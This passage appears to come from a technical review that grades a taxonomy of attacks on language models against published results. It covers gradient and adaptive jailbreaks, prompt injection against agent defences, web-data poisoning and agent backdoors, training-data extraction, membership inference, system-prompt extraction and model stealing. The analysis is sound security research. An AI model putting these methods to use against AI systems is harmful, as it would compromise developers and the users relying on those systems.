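An attacker can't try every string, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ different strings of only 20 tokens. The program therefore uses gradients to narrow the search. It represents each token as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and calculates how a small change in those numbers would affect the probability of the target reply. This indicates which replacement tokens might raise that probability. The estimate is rough because the program has to replace the whole token and can't just adjust its numbers slightly, so it tests many candidates,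 keeps the best and repeats the process.

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues published in 2023, made this method famous. According to Nasr and colleagues, it usually takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to produce a string of 20 tokens. They consider current gradient attacks on text unreliable and generally recommend methods that work directly on the wording.

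Calculating a gradient requires white-box access, because it involves working backwards from the reply through every layer of the model, using the parameters at each one. A chat service returns only text. Some programming interfaces also return token probabilities, which let an attacker check whether a random change to the input helped, but the attacker still has no gradient to guide the choice of the next change.

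An attacker can instead optimise the string on an open model and send the result to a closed one. GCG's reputation rests partly on reports that its strings transferred to closed models of the time. Transfer works only if both models share the weakness, so a string that exploits a peculiarity of one model will probably fail on another. Xu and colleagues found that LLM-Adaptive, which combines a prompt template with optimised tokens, transferred best of the thirteen methods they tested. It succeeded in 43 per cent of cases on a new model, less than half its success rate on the original models. They attribute the transfer to a tendency, shared by many models, to continue from an agreeable opening. All three new models were open, so the test provides little evidence about transfer to closed services.

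In Xu and colleagues' main results, LLM-Adaptive succeeded at least 91 per cent of the time on each of the five open models. Among the five closed models, it reached 95 per cent on GPT-3.5-Turbo, which dates from 2023, and 5 per cent or less on the other four. Open weights may have made the attack easier, or the newer closed models may have had better safety training, but the comparison can't separate the two explanations. Xu and colleagues also contradict themselves about the access the attack needs, listing it as black-box with a substitute model in one place and as white-box and gradient-based in another.

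### Embeddings and images

In an embedding-space attack, the attacker adjusts the input embeddings directly instead of choosing real tokens, and can therefore follow the gradient in small steps rather than jumping from word to word. The result usually corresponds to no text anyone could type, so only someone running the model can feed it in, which limits the attack to open models. Zahid and colleagues rate it high on all three counts. A person with that much control could often also retrain the model to stop refusing, so the attack is a remote concern for a university that uses a hosted chatbot.

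Images offer some of the same freedom to an outsider. A picture is already a grid of numbers, and the attacker can change each one slightly. If *v* is the original picture and *δ* the change, the task becomes

$$\max_{\delta}\;p_\theta(y\mid q,v+\delta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad|\delta_j|\le\varepsilon\ \text{for every pixel value } j,$$

where *ε* is small enough that a person would not notice the difference. Unlike a set of altered embeddings, the finished picture is an ordinary file that anyone can upload. The attacker still needs gradients to produce it, from the target or from a similar open model.

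Nasr and colleagues write that simple gradient methods broke the defences of image classifiers far more effectively than any human could, and that researchers expected the same of language models. Skilled people, however, have routinely beaten algorithms at attacking models through text. A model that accepts images and text is vulnerable to both automated image attacks and human-written text attacks. Neither Nasr and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues tested adversarial images, so their success rates apply only to text.

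Zahid and colleagues list a "square" attack under hijacking and grade its sophistication as low. They describe it as making square-shaped changes at random positions in the input text. The entry comes from work on image classifiers. Square Attack, which Andriushchenko and colleagues published in 2020, fools these classifiers by changing square patches of pixels at random and keeping the changes that help. Text is a sequence and has no squares, so it's unclear what the entry means for a language model. The low grade is also questionable. The method needs no gradients or knowledge of the model's interior, but an attacker still has to program a search, score each result and send many queries.

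### Whether higher grades succeed more often

Xu and colleagues provide the broadest recent comparison of jailbreaks, testing thirteen methods against ten models with the harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard test set from 2024. They do not grade the methods by sophistication, but several are similar enough to entries in Zahid and colleagues' taxonomy to compare. The last column gives the average number of tokens each attack used on Llama 3 8B.

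| Method | Technique | Nearest entry and its grade | Average success (%) | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BON | Random small changes to the text | Obfuscation, low | 18 | 28,781 |
| CipherChat | Request in a cipher | Token smuggling, low | 27 | 3,890 |
| Flip | Reordered text | Obfuscation, low | 42 | 2,406 |
| PAP | Persuasive arguments | Ad hoc jailbreak, medium | 49 | 13,790 |
| ActorBreaker | Gradual steering over several turns | Multi-step jailbreak, medium | 61 | 81,789 |
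| ReNeLLM | Rewritten request inside another task | Ad hoc jailbreak, medium | 67 | 5,682 |
| LLM-Adaptive | Template with optimised tokens | Token-level jailbreak, high | 58 | 444,005 |

Success rises from low to medium sophistication, but not from medium to high. The average for LLM-Adaptive is misleading because the attack worked almost every time on some models and hardly at all on others. Xu and colleagues measure this unevenness with an index that sums the squares of each model's share of an attack's total success. With ten models, the index is 0.10 if an attack works equally well on all of them and 1 if it works on only one. LLM-Adaptive scored 0.16, compared with 0.11 for ActorBreaker.

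The difference is clearest on the resistant models. On OpenAI's o1-mini, the three low-grade methods succeeded in 0 to 3.5 per cent of cases and LLM-Adaptive in none, while ActorBreaker reached 53 per cent and ReNeLLM 68.5 per cent. A well-constructed story would have worked better against that model than an optimisation program.

Greater effort did buy consistency in one respect. Xu and colleagues generated ten prompts for each of twelve harmful questions and calculated how much the results varied. On a scale where 0.5 is the maximum, LLM-Adaptive averaged 0.03 and ReNeLLM 0.44, so ReNeLLM's high average conceals many failures on individual prompts. (The measure has a flaw: an attack that always fails would score a perfect zero.)

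The table includes only one high-grade method, which represents just one kind of high-grade attack. The taxonomy also grades prompt divergence high, although that attack consists of conflicting instructions in ordinary language. The newest model dates from the first half of 2025, so the absolute rates won't apply to current systems, and the order of the methods may have changed.

Success also depends on whether the attacker knows what to expect from the defence. In tests by Xu and colleagues, a defence called Circuit Breakers, which retrains the model to resist harmful requests, cut LLM-Adaptive's successes by about 90 per cent. Nasr and colleagues attacked the same defence with a method that learned from its responses, and succeeded on every HarmBench request they tried.

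### Attackers who adapt

Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defences in this way. They argue that a defence has to withstand an attacker who studies it, whereas developers often test with a fixed list of old attacks. Each of their attacks repeats a loop of proposing inputs, scoring the results and using the best ones to improve the next proposals. They ran the loop in four ways.

The gradient version was GCG, which Nasr and colleagues used against only one defence. In the reinforcement learning version, a language model wrote attacks, saw the response and a score, and had five rounds to improve. Training also gradually adjusted the attacking model. The search version kept a varied collection of promising attacks and had another language model rewrite them, for up to 800 queries. The fourth version was a competition with more than 500 participants and 20,000 dollars in prizes.

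Eight of the defences deal with prompt injection in AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where an agent does tasks such as managing emails and calendars. For seven of these defences, the table compares the percentage of injections that succeeded with AgentDojo's fixed attack and with the search.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
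|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 100 | 0 | 75 |
| Spotlighting | 28 | 99 | 0 | 47 |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21 | 95 | 0 | 69 |
| Protect AI detector | 15 | 90 | 0 | 81 |
| PromptGuard | 26 | 94 | 0 | 75 |
| Model Armor | 28 | 90 | 0 | 56 |
| PIGuard | 0 | 71 | 0 | 49 |
| MELON | 0 | 89 | 0 | 71 |

GPT-5 Mini looked completely secure against the fixed attack, even without a defence, but the search broke it in three-quarters of cases. The PIGuard filter resisted attacks best on Gemini, but with it the agent completed only 39 per cent of its legitimate tasks, down from 74 per cent without it.

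In tests against MELON, knowing how the defence worked helped the attacker, but most attacks succeeded without that knowledge. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a neutral one. If the agent takes the same actions again, the instructions must have come from the retrieved text. On the open model Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded against MELON in 76 per cent of cases without any information about the defence. When Nasr and colleagues supplied a full description, the search found injections that worked only in the first run, and the rate rose to 95 per cent.

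Against RPO, a defence that adds an optimised protective prompt, the gradient attack succeeded in 96 per cent of cases and reinforcement learning in 98 per cent. This was the only direct comparison between gradients and a method that works on the wording, and it gives no reason to expect more from the gradient attack, which needs white-box access. Nasr and colleagues saw the search try encodings, foreign languages, unusual formats and fake system messages, but noticed no new strategies. The sophistication was in the program that combined and refined these tricks, many of which the taxonomy would grade low on their own.

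Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers generous computing resources to test whether the defences could fail, rather than how hard they were to break. The number of queries is still a useful indication of difficulty. When the search succeeded against an undefended agent, it typically needed 13 queries for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 58 for GPT-5 Mini.

Human participants and the automated search attempted 29 of the same scenarios. At least one participant succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69 per cent, but this compares hundreds of people with a single automated run. Only three participants attempted all 29. The best succeeded in 75 per cent, and the other two did worse than the search. Most individual submissions in the competition failed, and results varied between participants even on the same model and task. All participants used the same text box and had the same access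 to the agent.

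## Attacks through training data and altered weights

An attacker who gets something into a model's training data may affect everyone who later uses the model, without sending it a prompt. But the attacker has much less control than someone typing into a chat window. An outsider usually doesn't know when the next model will train, which text the developer will keep or how later training will change the attack's effect. Zahid and colleagues list three entries for poisoning and four for backdoors. Together, these cover attacks through public web text, a curated dataset, a fine-tuning service and a published model.

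### How planted text enters a corpus

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) described two ways to guarantee that chosen material ends up in a dataset. One is to buy expired domains that are still on a dataset's list of web addresses. The other is to edit a page on a site such as Wikipedia just before a dataset copies it, so that moderators don't have time to undo the change. This works when the dataset copies the site at a predictable time.

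Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recall in *Anti-AI in the Wild* that the first attack would have cost about 60 dollars, the price of enough domains to control 0.01 per cent of either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections of captioned images. For LAION-400M, that is around 40,000 images, at roughly a seventh of a cent each.

That price is a poor guide to the cost of poisoning a language model today. The 2023 researchers added integrity checks to the most popular download tool so that it can reject files that have changed since the dataset was published. They also suggested copying pages in random order, or waiting for moderators to correct recent edits. Much of the text for language models now comes from Common Crawl, a public archive that stores the pages themselves. An attacker has to put text on those pages before the crawler visits, and the text then has to pass the developer's filters.

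Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds for text posted in public comment sections. They found comments on 3.4 per cent of 181,857 archived pages. They then replaced existing comments in the saved pages with their own text and ran standard processing tools. The software that extracts a page's main text kept 71.9 per cent of the planted comments. Filters for length, repetition, language and quality then let through 5.5 per cent of the pages that remained. The chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds is therefore

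$$0.034\times0.719\times0.055\approx0.0013.$$

At that rate, an attacker would need to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 into the corpus. But an attacker can see which pages have comments, and trying only those reduces the number to about 6,300. The true figure is probably higher, because the experiment used saved pages and so didn't account for moderators or spam filters. Advertisements didn't work because their content didn't appear in the extracted text.

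Filters mostly check whether a document looks like good text or code, not whether it is correct. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues tested this with Poison Fountain, a service that opponents of AI use to feed faulty material to crawlers. Two-thirds of its code samples contained fabricated facts, misused programming interfaces or broken logic, yet 93.6 per cent passed a public filtering pipeline, compared with 95.0 per cent of real code. Another kind of tool traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages, and a trivial change in punctuation raised the pass rate of its output from 16.4 to 91.9 per cent.

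The 2023 researchers knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues have since found 564 documents from such tools in Common Crawl and one in FineWeb, a training dataset. They did not show that these documents changed any model's behaviour.

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed planted gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of planted claims, such as praise for one company over its rival. Such claims can survive because they are plausible sentences, which a rewriting model is less likely to remove than nonsense.

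### How a trigger becomes tied to a response

During training, a model learns which text is likely to follow which. If a rare phrase always comes before a certain behaviour in the training data, the model can learn to produce that behaviour whenever it encounters the phrase. Clean documents hardly ever contain the phrase, so training on them does little to weaken the connection. The model also learns from them to behave normally when the phrase is absent, which keeps the backdoor hidden.

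Clean data can help the attacker, as Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning*. They told a model to answer only in German and had it generate 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, trained only on these lists, never answered ordinary questions in German. Clarke and colleagues then added 100,000 lists that the model had generated for other users without the German instruction. After training on the mixture, the copy answered in German 72 per cent of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

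They explain this with a simple regression model. Let *a* be the part of the behaviour that the model attributes to the task (continuing a list) and *b* the part it attributes to the trigger (the name). The two kinds of example then require

$$\text{poisoned: } a+b=1,\qquad\text{clean: } a=0.$$

The poisoned examples alone fit any split between *a* and *b*, and training tends to favour the task, so the behaviour doesn't appear in an unrelated conversation. An auditor who trains a test model on only a suspicious batch of data could therefore wrongly conclude that the batch is harmless. Adding the clean examples forces *a* to zero, so the trigger has to account for all of the behaviour. A trait passes through unrelated numbers only between copies of the same model, but Clarke and colleagues also found the effect with lists of bird names and with an image classifier, neither of which has that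 restriction.

A composite backdoor produces its planted behaviour only when several triggers appear together, such as one in the system prompt and another in the user's message. The training data also needs examples that pair just one of these triggers with a normal answer, or the model may learn to respond to either trigger alone. With these examples, a tester who happens to use only one trigger will see nothing unusual.

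### A fixed number or a fixed share

Researchers used to measure poison as a percentage of the training data. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, poisoned 0.1 per cent of the data for models of up to 7 billion parameters. Three of their four attacks still had measurable effects after the models were trained as chatbots. The simplest attack, which made the model produce gibberish, required poisoning only 0.001 per cent of the data.

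Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the percentage of poisoned data was the right measure. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The team repeated every combination three times, producing 72 models.

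Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then random tokens. Souly and colleagues measured success by the rise in perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text. A rise of 50 meant the text was noticeably degraded. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean data as the smallest.

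The difference matters a great deal to the attacker. If a model has *N* parameters and each poisoned document has *L* tokens, poisoning a share *f* of the data takes

$$\frac{20fN}{L}$$

documents, which grows in proportion to the model. The poisoned documents in the experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, so the two assumptions compare as follows.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Documents needed for 0.1% | 250 documents as a share |
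|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 7,100 | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 24,000 | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 83,000 | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 155,000 | 0.00016% |

Poisoning 0.1 per cent of a corpus of 11 trillion tokens would take about 6.5 million documents. If the fixed number still applied at that size, the attacker would need only 250, but Souly and colleagues did not test a corpus nearly that large.

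Given these numbers and the survival rate for comments, an attacker targeting the 13-billion-parameter model would have to post roughly 3.9 million comments to reach 0.1 per cent, or roughly 6,300 to reach 250 documents. Both figures are probably too low, because the comments Graf and colleagues tested averaged 37.5 words, far shorter than the documents Souly and colleagues planted, and because rewriting removes gibberish.

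The fixed number also appeared in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to make GPT-3.5 Turbo switch to German after a trigger. The success rate passed 80 per cent with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. They fitted a formula to the results, where *A* is the success rate, *n* the size of the dataset and *β* the number of poisoned examples:

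$$A=\left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{\beta}}.$$

According to this formula, an attacker needs about five more examples when the dataset is a hundred times larger. The formula also puts the 80 per cent mark at 32 to 37 examples, which is below the observed range, so it is better for estimating how slowly the required number grows than for estimating the number itself.

More clean data dilutes the general damage that poisoning does to a model, but it gives little protection against a backdoor. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured general damage as the relative rise in perplexity on clean text. The rise was roughly *Cεᵃ*, where *ε* is the poisoned share of the data and *C* and *a* depend on the model and the stage of training. If the corpus doubles and the amount of poison stays the same, the damage falls by a factor of 2ᵃ.

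### More harmful behaviour

Souly and colleagues chose gibberish partly because they could measure it without further training. They say they did not establish whether such backdoors survive realistic safety training, or whether a more complex behaviour would require more poisoned data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* also cautions that the result doesn't prove 250 documents could make a frontier model steal data.

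After planting the German backdoor, the researchers tried to remove it by fine-tuning the models to answer German questions in English. Between 50 and 100 such examples greatly weakened the backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and similar training almost eliminated it in Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. This was a fairly easy test, though, because the new examples directly opposed the planted behaviour. A developer who doesn't know what an attacker has planted can't choose examples so precisely.

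Two studies from 2026 planted backdoors in agents, where a backdoor can cause an action and not just bad text. One of them, *SilentCall*, describes 161 fine-tuning runs that tried to plant a hidden tool call (a request that other software carries out) in Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data. The backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49 per cent of the data, and it became common only from about 1,000.

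Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, studied the whole process from pretraining on web text to building an agent. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which at most 0.1 per cent were poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The poisoned data was meant to make the agents download and run a program chosen by the attacker.

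The results depended heavily on the trigger. When the trigger was a company's name in a file path, the 4-billion-parameter agent ran the malicious command in at least one of 32 attempts on 92.7 per cent of prompts. When it was a rare string of characters, the figure was 10.5 per cent. Success rates per attempt may be much lower, since an average of only 8 per cent could produce the first figure. But an agent may encounter a common trigger many times a day, and the attacker needs only one success. The poisoned models performed as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks, so routine testing would not have exposed the backdoor.

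Hu and colleagues also tested smaller amounts of poisoned data, using the rare trigger and one training run at each level. The table compares those runs with the other experiments.

| Experiment | Planted behaviour | Poisoned examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, pre-training | Gibberish | 250 | Worked at all four model sizes |
| Souly and colleagues, fine-tuning | Switch to German | 50 to 90 | Over 80% success |
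| *SilentCall*, fine-tuning | Hidden tool call | About 1,000 | Backdoor commonly installed |
| Hu and colleagues, pre-training | Malicious command | 2,500 | 1.4% of prompts, in 32 attempts |
| Hu and colleagues, pre-training | Malicious command | About 500,000 | 20% of prompts, in 32 attempts |

The 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that were enough to make a model produce gibberish. The experiments differ too much for an exact comparison, but a similar amount of poisoned data achieved far less when the planted behaviour was an action and the model went through further training. The number of poisoned examples an attack needs may stay constant as models grow and still be much larger for the behaviours that matter most.

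It is unclear whether larger models are more vulnerable. Hu and colleagues found that success with the file-path trigger rose from 13.1 per cent in their smallest model to 92.7 per cent in their largest. Graf and colleagues planted preferences between rival companies and found that larger models kept less of the effect after fine-tuning. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40 per cent, while one with 709 million kept less than 15 per cent. The two studies cover overlapping sizes, so size alone can't explain the disagreement. One possible reason is that a preference without a trigger can affect any answer, which gives later training more chances to correct it.

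### Datasets, fine-tuning services and published models

An attacker who contributes to a curated dataset has fewer filters to get past than one who posts on the web, but a person may read the contribution. Success also depends on the learning rate and the order of the data, which a contributor doesn't normally control. The learning rate sets how much the model changes at each step. In one set of tests on GPT-3.5 Turbo, Souly and colleagues found that lowering it raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80 per cent success from 20 to 90. When all the poisoned examples came at the start of fine-tuning an open Llama model, enough clean data afterwards removed the backdoor almost completely.

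A customer of a fine-tuning service supplies the whole dataset and can test the finished model immediately. The provider may screen the examples, but Souly and colleagues used OpenAI's service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests when the prompt contained a trigger. The victim would be anyone who later uses the customer's application, or the provider whose rules the model now breaks.

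An attacker who publishes a model has the most control, because they can change its weights directly and test the backdoor before anyone downloads it. They still have to balance poisoned and clean data, because *SilentCall* reports that the clean examples kept the backdoor conditional on its trigger, so using more poisoned than clean data risked exposing it. Malicious code in a model's files and bit flips in memory are different attacks, on software and hardware.

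Attackers can also publish an adapter, a small set of weights that a user adds to an existing model. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) compares two models from the same family and finds that the 7-billion-parameter model needed fewer poisoned examples than the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The tests on the larger model used at most 50 poisoned examples.

### How well the grades fit

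Zahid and colleagues grade pre-training poisoning as low in sophistication because anyone can edit a public source such as Wikipedia. That grade is fair for planting the text, and for an attacker who only wants to add bad material to the web and doesn't care what happens to it.

An attacker who wants a particular behaviour has a harder task. The text must survive filters and perhaps rewriting, enough of it must reach the same training run, and the effect must outlast later training. The attacker can check only by trying the trigger once the model is released, and if nothing happens, cannot tell which stage failed. Rehearsing the whole process, as Hu and colleagues did, means training models from scratch, which takes skill of the kind rated high in the taxonomy.

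The low grade for a pre-trained backdoor depends on the assumption that the attacker already controls the training. An attacker without that control could download an open model, fine-tune it on a mixture of clean and poisoned examples, and publish the result. This takes several steps and some knowledge of training, so a medium grade would fit the taxonomy's definitions better.

Zahid and colleagues grade fine-tuning poisoning as high in their text but medium in their table. The evidence favours medium, because Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor through a public fine-tuning service with fewer than 100 examples and no access to the model's parameters. However, they used an old model, and current services may screen data more carefully.

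The high grade for composite backdoors rests on the claim that the attacker must understand the model's internal workings. But Souly and colleagues cite a composite attack that Huang and others carried out in 2023 by poisoning an instruction dataset, which requires control of the examples but no knowledge of the model's internals. Activating the backdoor may be harder than planting it, since the attacker has to get every trigger into the same input, including any in the system prompt, which an outsider can't normally edit.

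## Attacks that extract data or the model itself

Some attackers want to extract text from the training data, confirm that a particular record was in it, obtain the developer's system prompt, or make a working copy of the model. They don't need the system to misbehave, and a single message in such an attack can look like an ordinary question. Much of the difficulty is working out what the answers prove. Zahid and colleagues rate seven entries with these aims as follows.

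| Attack | Skills | Knowledge | Ease of exploitation (H = hard) | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data extraction | L | L | L | Low |
| Data leakage | M | L | M | Medium |
| Membership inference | M | M | L | Medium |
| Attribute inference | L | L | L | Low |
| System prompt leakage | H | H | M | High |
| Model gradient | H | H | H | High |
| Model theft | H | H | H | High |

### Recovering training text

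To recover a text the model may have memorised, the attacker can send its opening and let the model continue. The attack succeeds if the output matches the original continuation, word for word or nearly so. If *x* is the opening and *s*₁ to *s*ₘ are the tokens that originally followed it, a model with parameters *θ* reproduces them with probability

$$p_\theta(s\mid x)=\prod_{i=1}^{m}p_\theta(s_i\mid x,s_1,\ldots,s_{i-1}).$$

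A model that gives each correct token in a passage a 90 per cent chance will reproduce 50 tokens in a row only about once in 200 attempts. At 99 per cent, it will do so about 60 per cent of the time. Models rarely assign such high probabilities to ordinary prose unless they have memorised it, so a long verbatim match is strong evidence that the text was in the training data.

*Extracting books from production language models* (2026) applies this test to commercial models in two phases. The first starts from a short passage of a book, and the second repeatedly asks for more of the text, with settings chosen for each model. The researchers counted only long blocks of near-verbatim text. They recovered a few full books, all from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025. They had mostly picked books that another model, Llama 3.1 70B, was known to have memorised heavily, so the results are weak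 evidence about an average book.

An attacker looking for private data often doesn't know the text that precedes it, but can generate many samples and search them for memorised text. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) did this with GPT-2 in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*. They selected 1,800 promising samples and confirmed that 604 contained memorised training text. An outsider may be unable to tell whether a sample is memorised, because a model can also invent a convincing name and telephone number.

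Zahid and colleagues grade training data extraction as low sophistication because they regard it as a single step. That is true of sending one query, but both of these studies needed several steps, including a way to recognise memorised text, so their attacks better fit the taxonomy's definition of medium.

Grading extraction as medium would also remove the conflict with data leakage, which Zahid and colleagues grade medium even though extraction is one of its methods. An attack that can be done in several ways is no harder than the easiest one that works, so data leakage can't be medium while extraction is low, unless leakage includes an extra task, such as confirming that the recovered details are real.

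### Deciding whether a record was in the training set

In membership inference, the attacker already has the record and wants to know whether the developer trained on it. A publisher might ask this about an article, or a researcher about the questions in a benchmark. The attacker submits the text *x* = *x*₁ … *x*ₜ and measures how well the model predicts it. The usual measure is the loss, the average negative log-probability of the tokens:

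$$\ell_\theta(x)=-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log p_\theta(x_i\mid x_1,\ldots,x_{i-1}).$$

Training lowers a model's loss on its training data, so the basic membership inference test classifies a text as training data when the loss is below a chosen threshold. But a cliché has a low loss whether or not the document containing it was in the training data. A better test subtracts the target model's loss from a reference model's loss on the same text, which shows whether the target predicts the text better than a similar model does.

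The likelihood ratio attack (LiRA) extends this idea by training many reference models, some with the record and some without. The attacker then compares how likely the target's loss would be in each group:

$$\Lambda(x)=\frac{p\big(\ell_\theta(x)\mid x\text{ in the training set}\big)}{p\big(\ell_\theta(x)\mid x\text{ not in the training set}\big)}.$$

A ratio well above 1 suggests that the record was in the training set. But training many reference models takes a lot of compute, so earlier researchers used weaker tests on large models or tried strong tests only on small ones. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025) ran LiRA on models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters and trained the reference models on more than 20 billion tokens of web text.

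LiRA had limited success, with an AUC below 0.7 in practical settings. AUC is the probability that the attacker gives a random member a higher score than a random non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If the two groups' scores followed bell curves of equal width and the AUC were 0.7, an attacker who accepted one false alarm per hundred non-members would identify fewer than 6 per cent of the members. Hayes and colleagues describe the success of weaker attacks as close to arbitrary.

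The largest model tested is tiny by current standards, so the result doesn't show how well LiRA would work on a frontier model. Such a model might memorise more, but an outsider would also find it far harder to train suitable reference models. The choice of comparison texts also matters, because if the non-members are newer than the members, a test may detect unfamiliar names and events rather than membership.

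Zahid and colleagues rate the ease of exploitation low and write that the attacker doesn't need a deep technical background. This is true of the threshold test if the interface returns token probabilities, but that test may do little better than chance. The attack that sometimes succeeds requires training language models repeatedly, which the taxonomy would normally rate high. The medium grade is a compromise between these two attacks.

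In attribute inference, the attacker tries to learn a characteristic such as a person's ethnicity or gender, even if the training data never states it. Zahid and colleagues grade it low because it takes a few simple steps. Asking the model is easy, but it may answer from a stereotype. To show that the attack works, the attacker must test it on people whose characteristics are known and beat the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer.

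### Revealing the system prompt

Developers often keep their system prompts confidential, because a prompt can contain much of the work that went into an application and reveal the rules an attacker wants to get around. Some developers also put passwords or connection details in their prompts, which an attacker can use to get into other systems if the prompt leaks.

*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) separates explicit requests, which ask for the system prompt outright, from implicit ones, which get the model to repeat or complete text that includes it. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (2026) describes output2prompt, which reconstructs the prompt without asking for it, using the model's responses to a fixed set of inputs. Attackers can also recover prompts from network traffic or shared caches.

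Success in extracting a system prompt can mean recovering an exact copy, a text with the same meaning or a list of the main rules. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* adds a measure of how much the recovered text helps with a later attack such as prompt injection, for which an inexact copy can be enough.

Plain requests can often extract system prompts. *Just Ask* (2026) reports that a coding agent extracted them from all 41 models it targeted, in an average of 2.8 turns. The 12 closed models took 4.8 turns on average, while six community fine-tunes took 1.3. Some search assistants refused direct requests but described the scope of their work when the question avoided the obvious terms. Other models, such as Grok, gave detailed answers without resistance, apparently by design.

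The 100 per cent success rate is hard to verify because many providers don't publish their system prompts, and a model can write a plausible one that it never received. If repeated attempts in separate conversations return the same unusual details, the model is less likely to have invented them, but only the operator can confirm the exact wording.

Zahid and colleagues rate the required skills and knowledge as high, arguing that the attacker has to understand the model's architecture and prompt engineering. But they also write that the attacker can succeed by trying different instructions. A few turns of conversation don't require knowledge of the architecture, so the rating should be low for a poorly protected chatbot. Medium would suit an application that filters requests or needs several turns.

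System prompts can be harder to extract from newer agents. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* argues that these agents have longer prompts and more protections around them, and it uses an automated search to find effective queries. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* describes a classifier that gives each query a risk score from 0 to 1. The classifier works well on naive single requests but is weaker against an attacker who adapts over several turns. A leak does much less harm if the operator keeps passwords out of the prompt and enforces permissions in ordinary software.

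### Recovering parameters through the interface

A thief who breaks into the developer's systems and copies the weight files gets the exact model. An attacker who can only query the model can sometimes calculate a small part of its weights. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this on commercial services in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*.

Their attack exploits the model's last step. Before choosing a token, the model has condensed the input *x* into a list of *d* numbers, *h*(*x*). It multiplies this list by a matrix *W* to get a score for every token in the vocabulary:

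$$z(x)=W\,h(x).$$

A model's vocabulary may contain tens of thousands of tokens, but the scores it gives them depend on only *d* numbers, so they can vary in only *d* independent directions. An attacker who collects more than *d* sets of scores and counts those directions learns *d*, the model's hidden dimension. The same calculation gives the model's output weight matrix, *W*, multiplied by an unknown *d* × *d* matrix.

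The interfaces returned probabilities for only a few of the most likely tokens, but they also let customers raise the chance of tokens they chose. The researchers could reconstruct the full list of scores by raising different tokens in turn.

"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" describes an attack that recovered the final matrix of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than 20 dollars and showed that their hidden dimensions were 1,024 and 2,048. The attack also found the hidden dimension of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the paper estimates that recovering that model's final matrix would cost less than 2,000 dollars in queries. The attack did not recover the rest of each model, so nobody could have used it to run a copy. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to make the attack harder. The defenses suggested in the paper include stopping customers from combining logit bias with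 log probabilities.

### Training an imitator

Distillation copies what a model does without finding its parameters. The attacker collects prompts *x*₁ to *x*ₙ and the target's answers *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, then trains another model to make those answers likely. If the imitator has parameters *φ*, training minimises

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log q_\phi(y_i\mid x_i).$$

The imitator can differ from the target in size and architecture. The attack succeeds if the imitator becomes better at the tasks the attacker cares about, such as programming, even if its answers differ from the target's. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones. Distillation becomes an attack when someone covertly distils a model whose owner forbids it.

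Zahid and colleagues define model theft as deriving the target's architecture, parameters and hyperparameters, but the steps they list amount to distillation. Their separate entry for model gradient attacks also describes training a replica, but without the original input data. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues calculate real parameters of the target without any training. Their attack therefore fits the definition of model theft, but not the listed steps or the model gradient entry.

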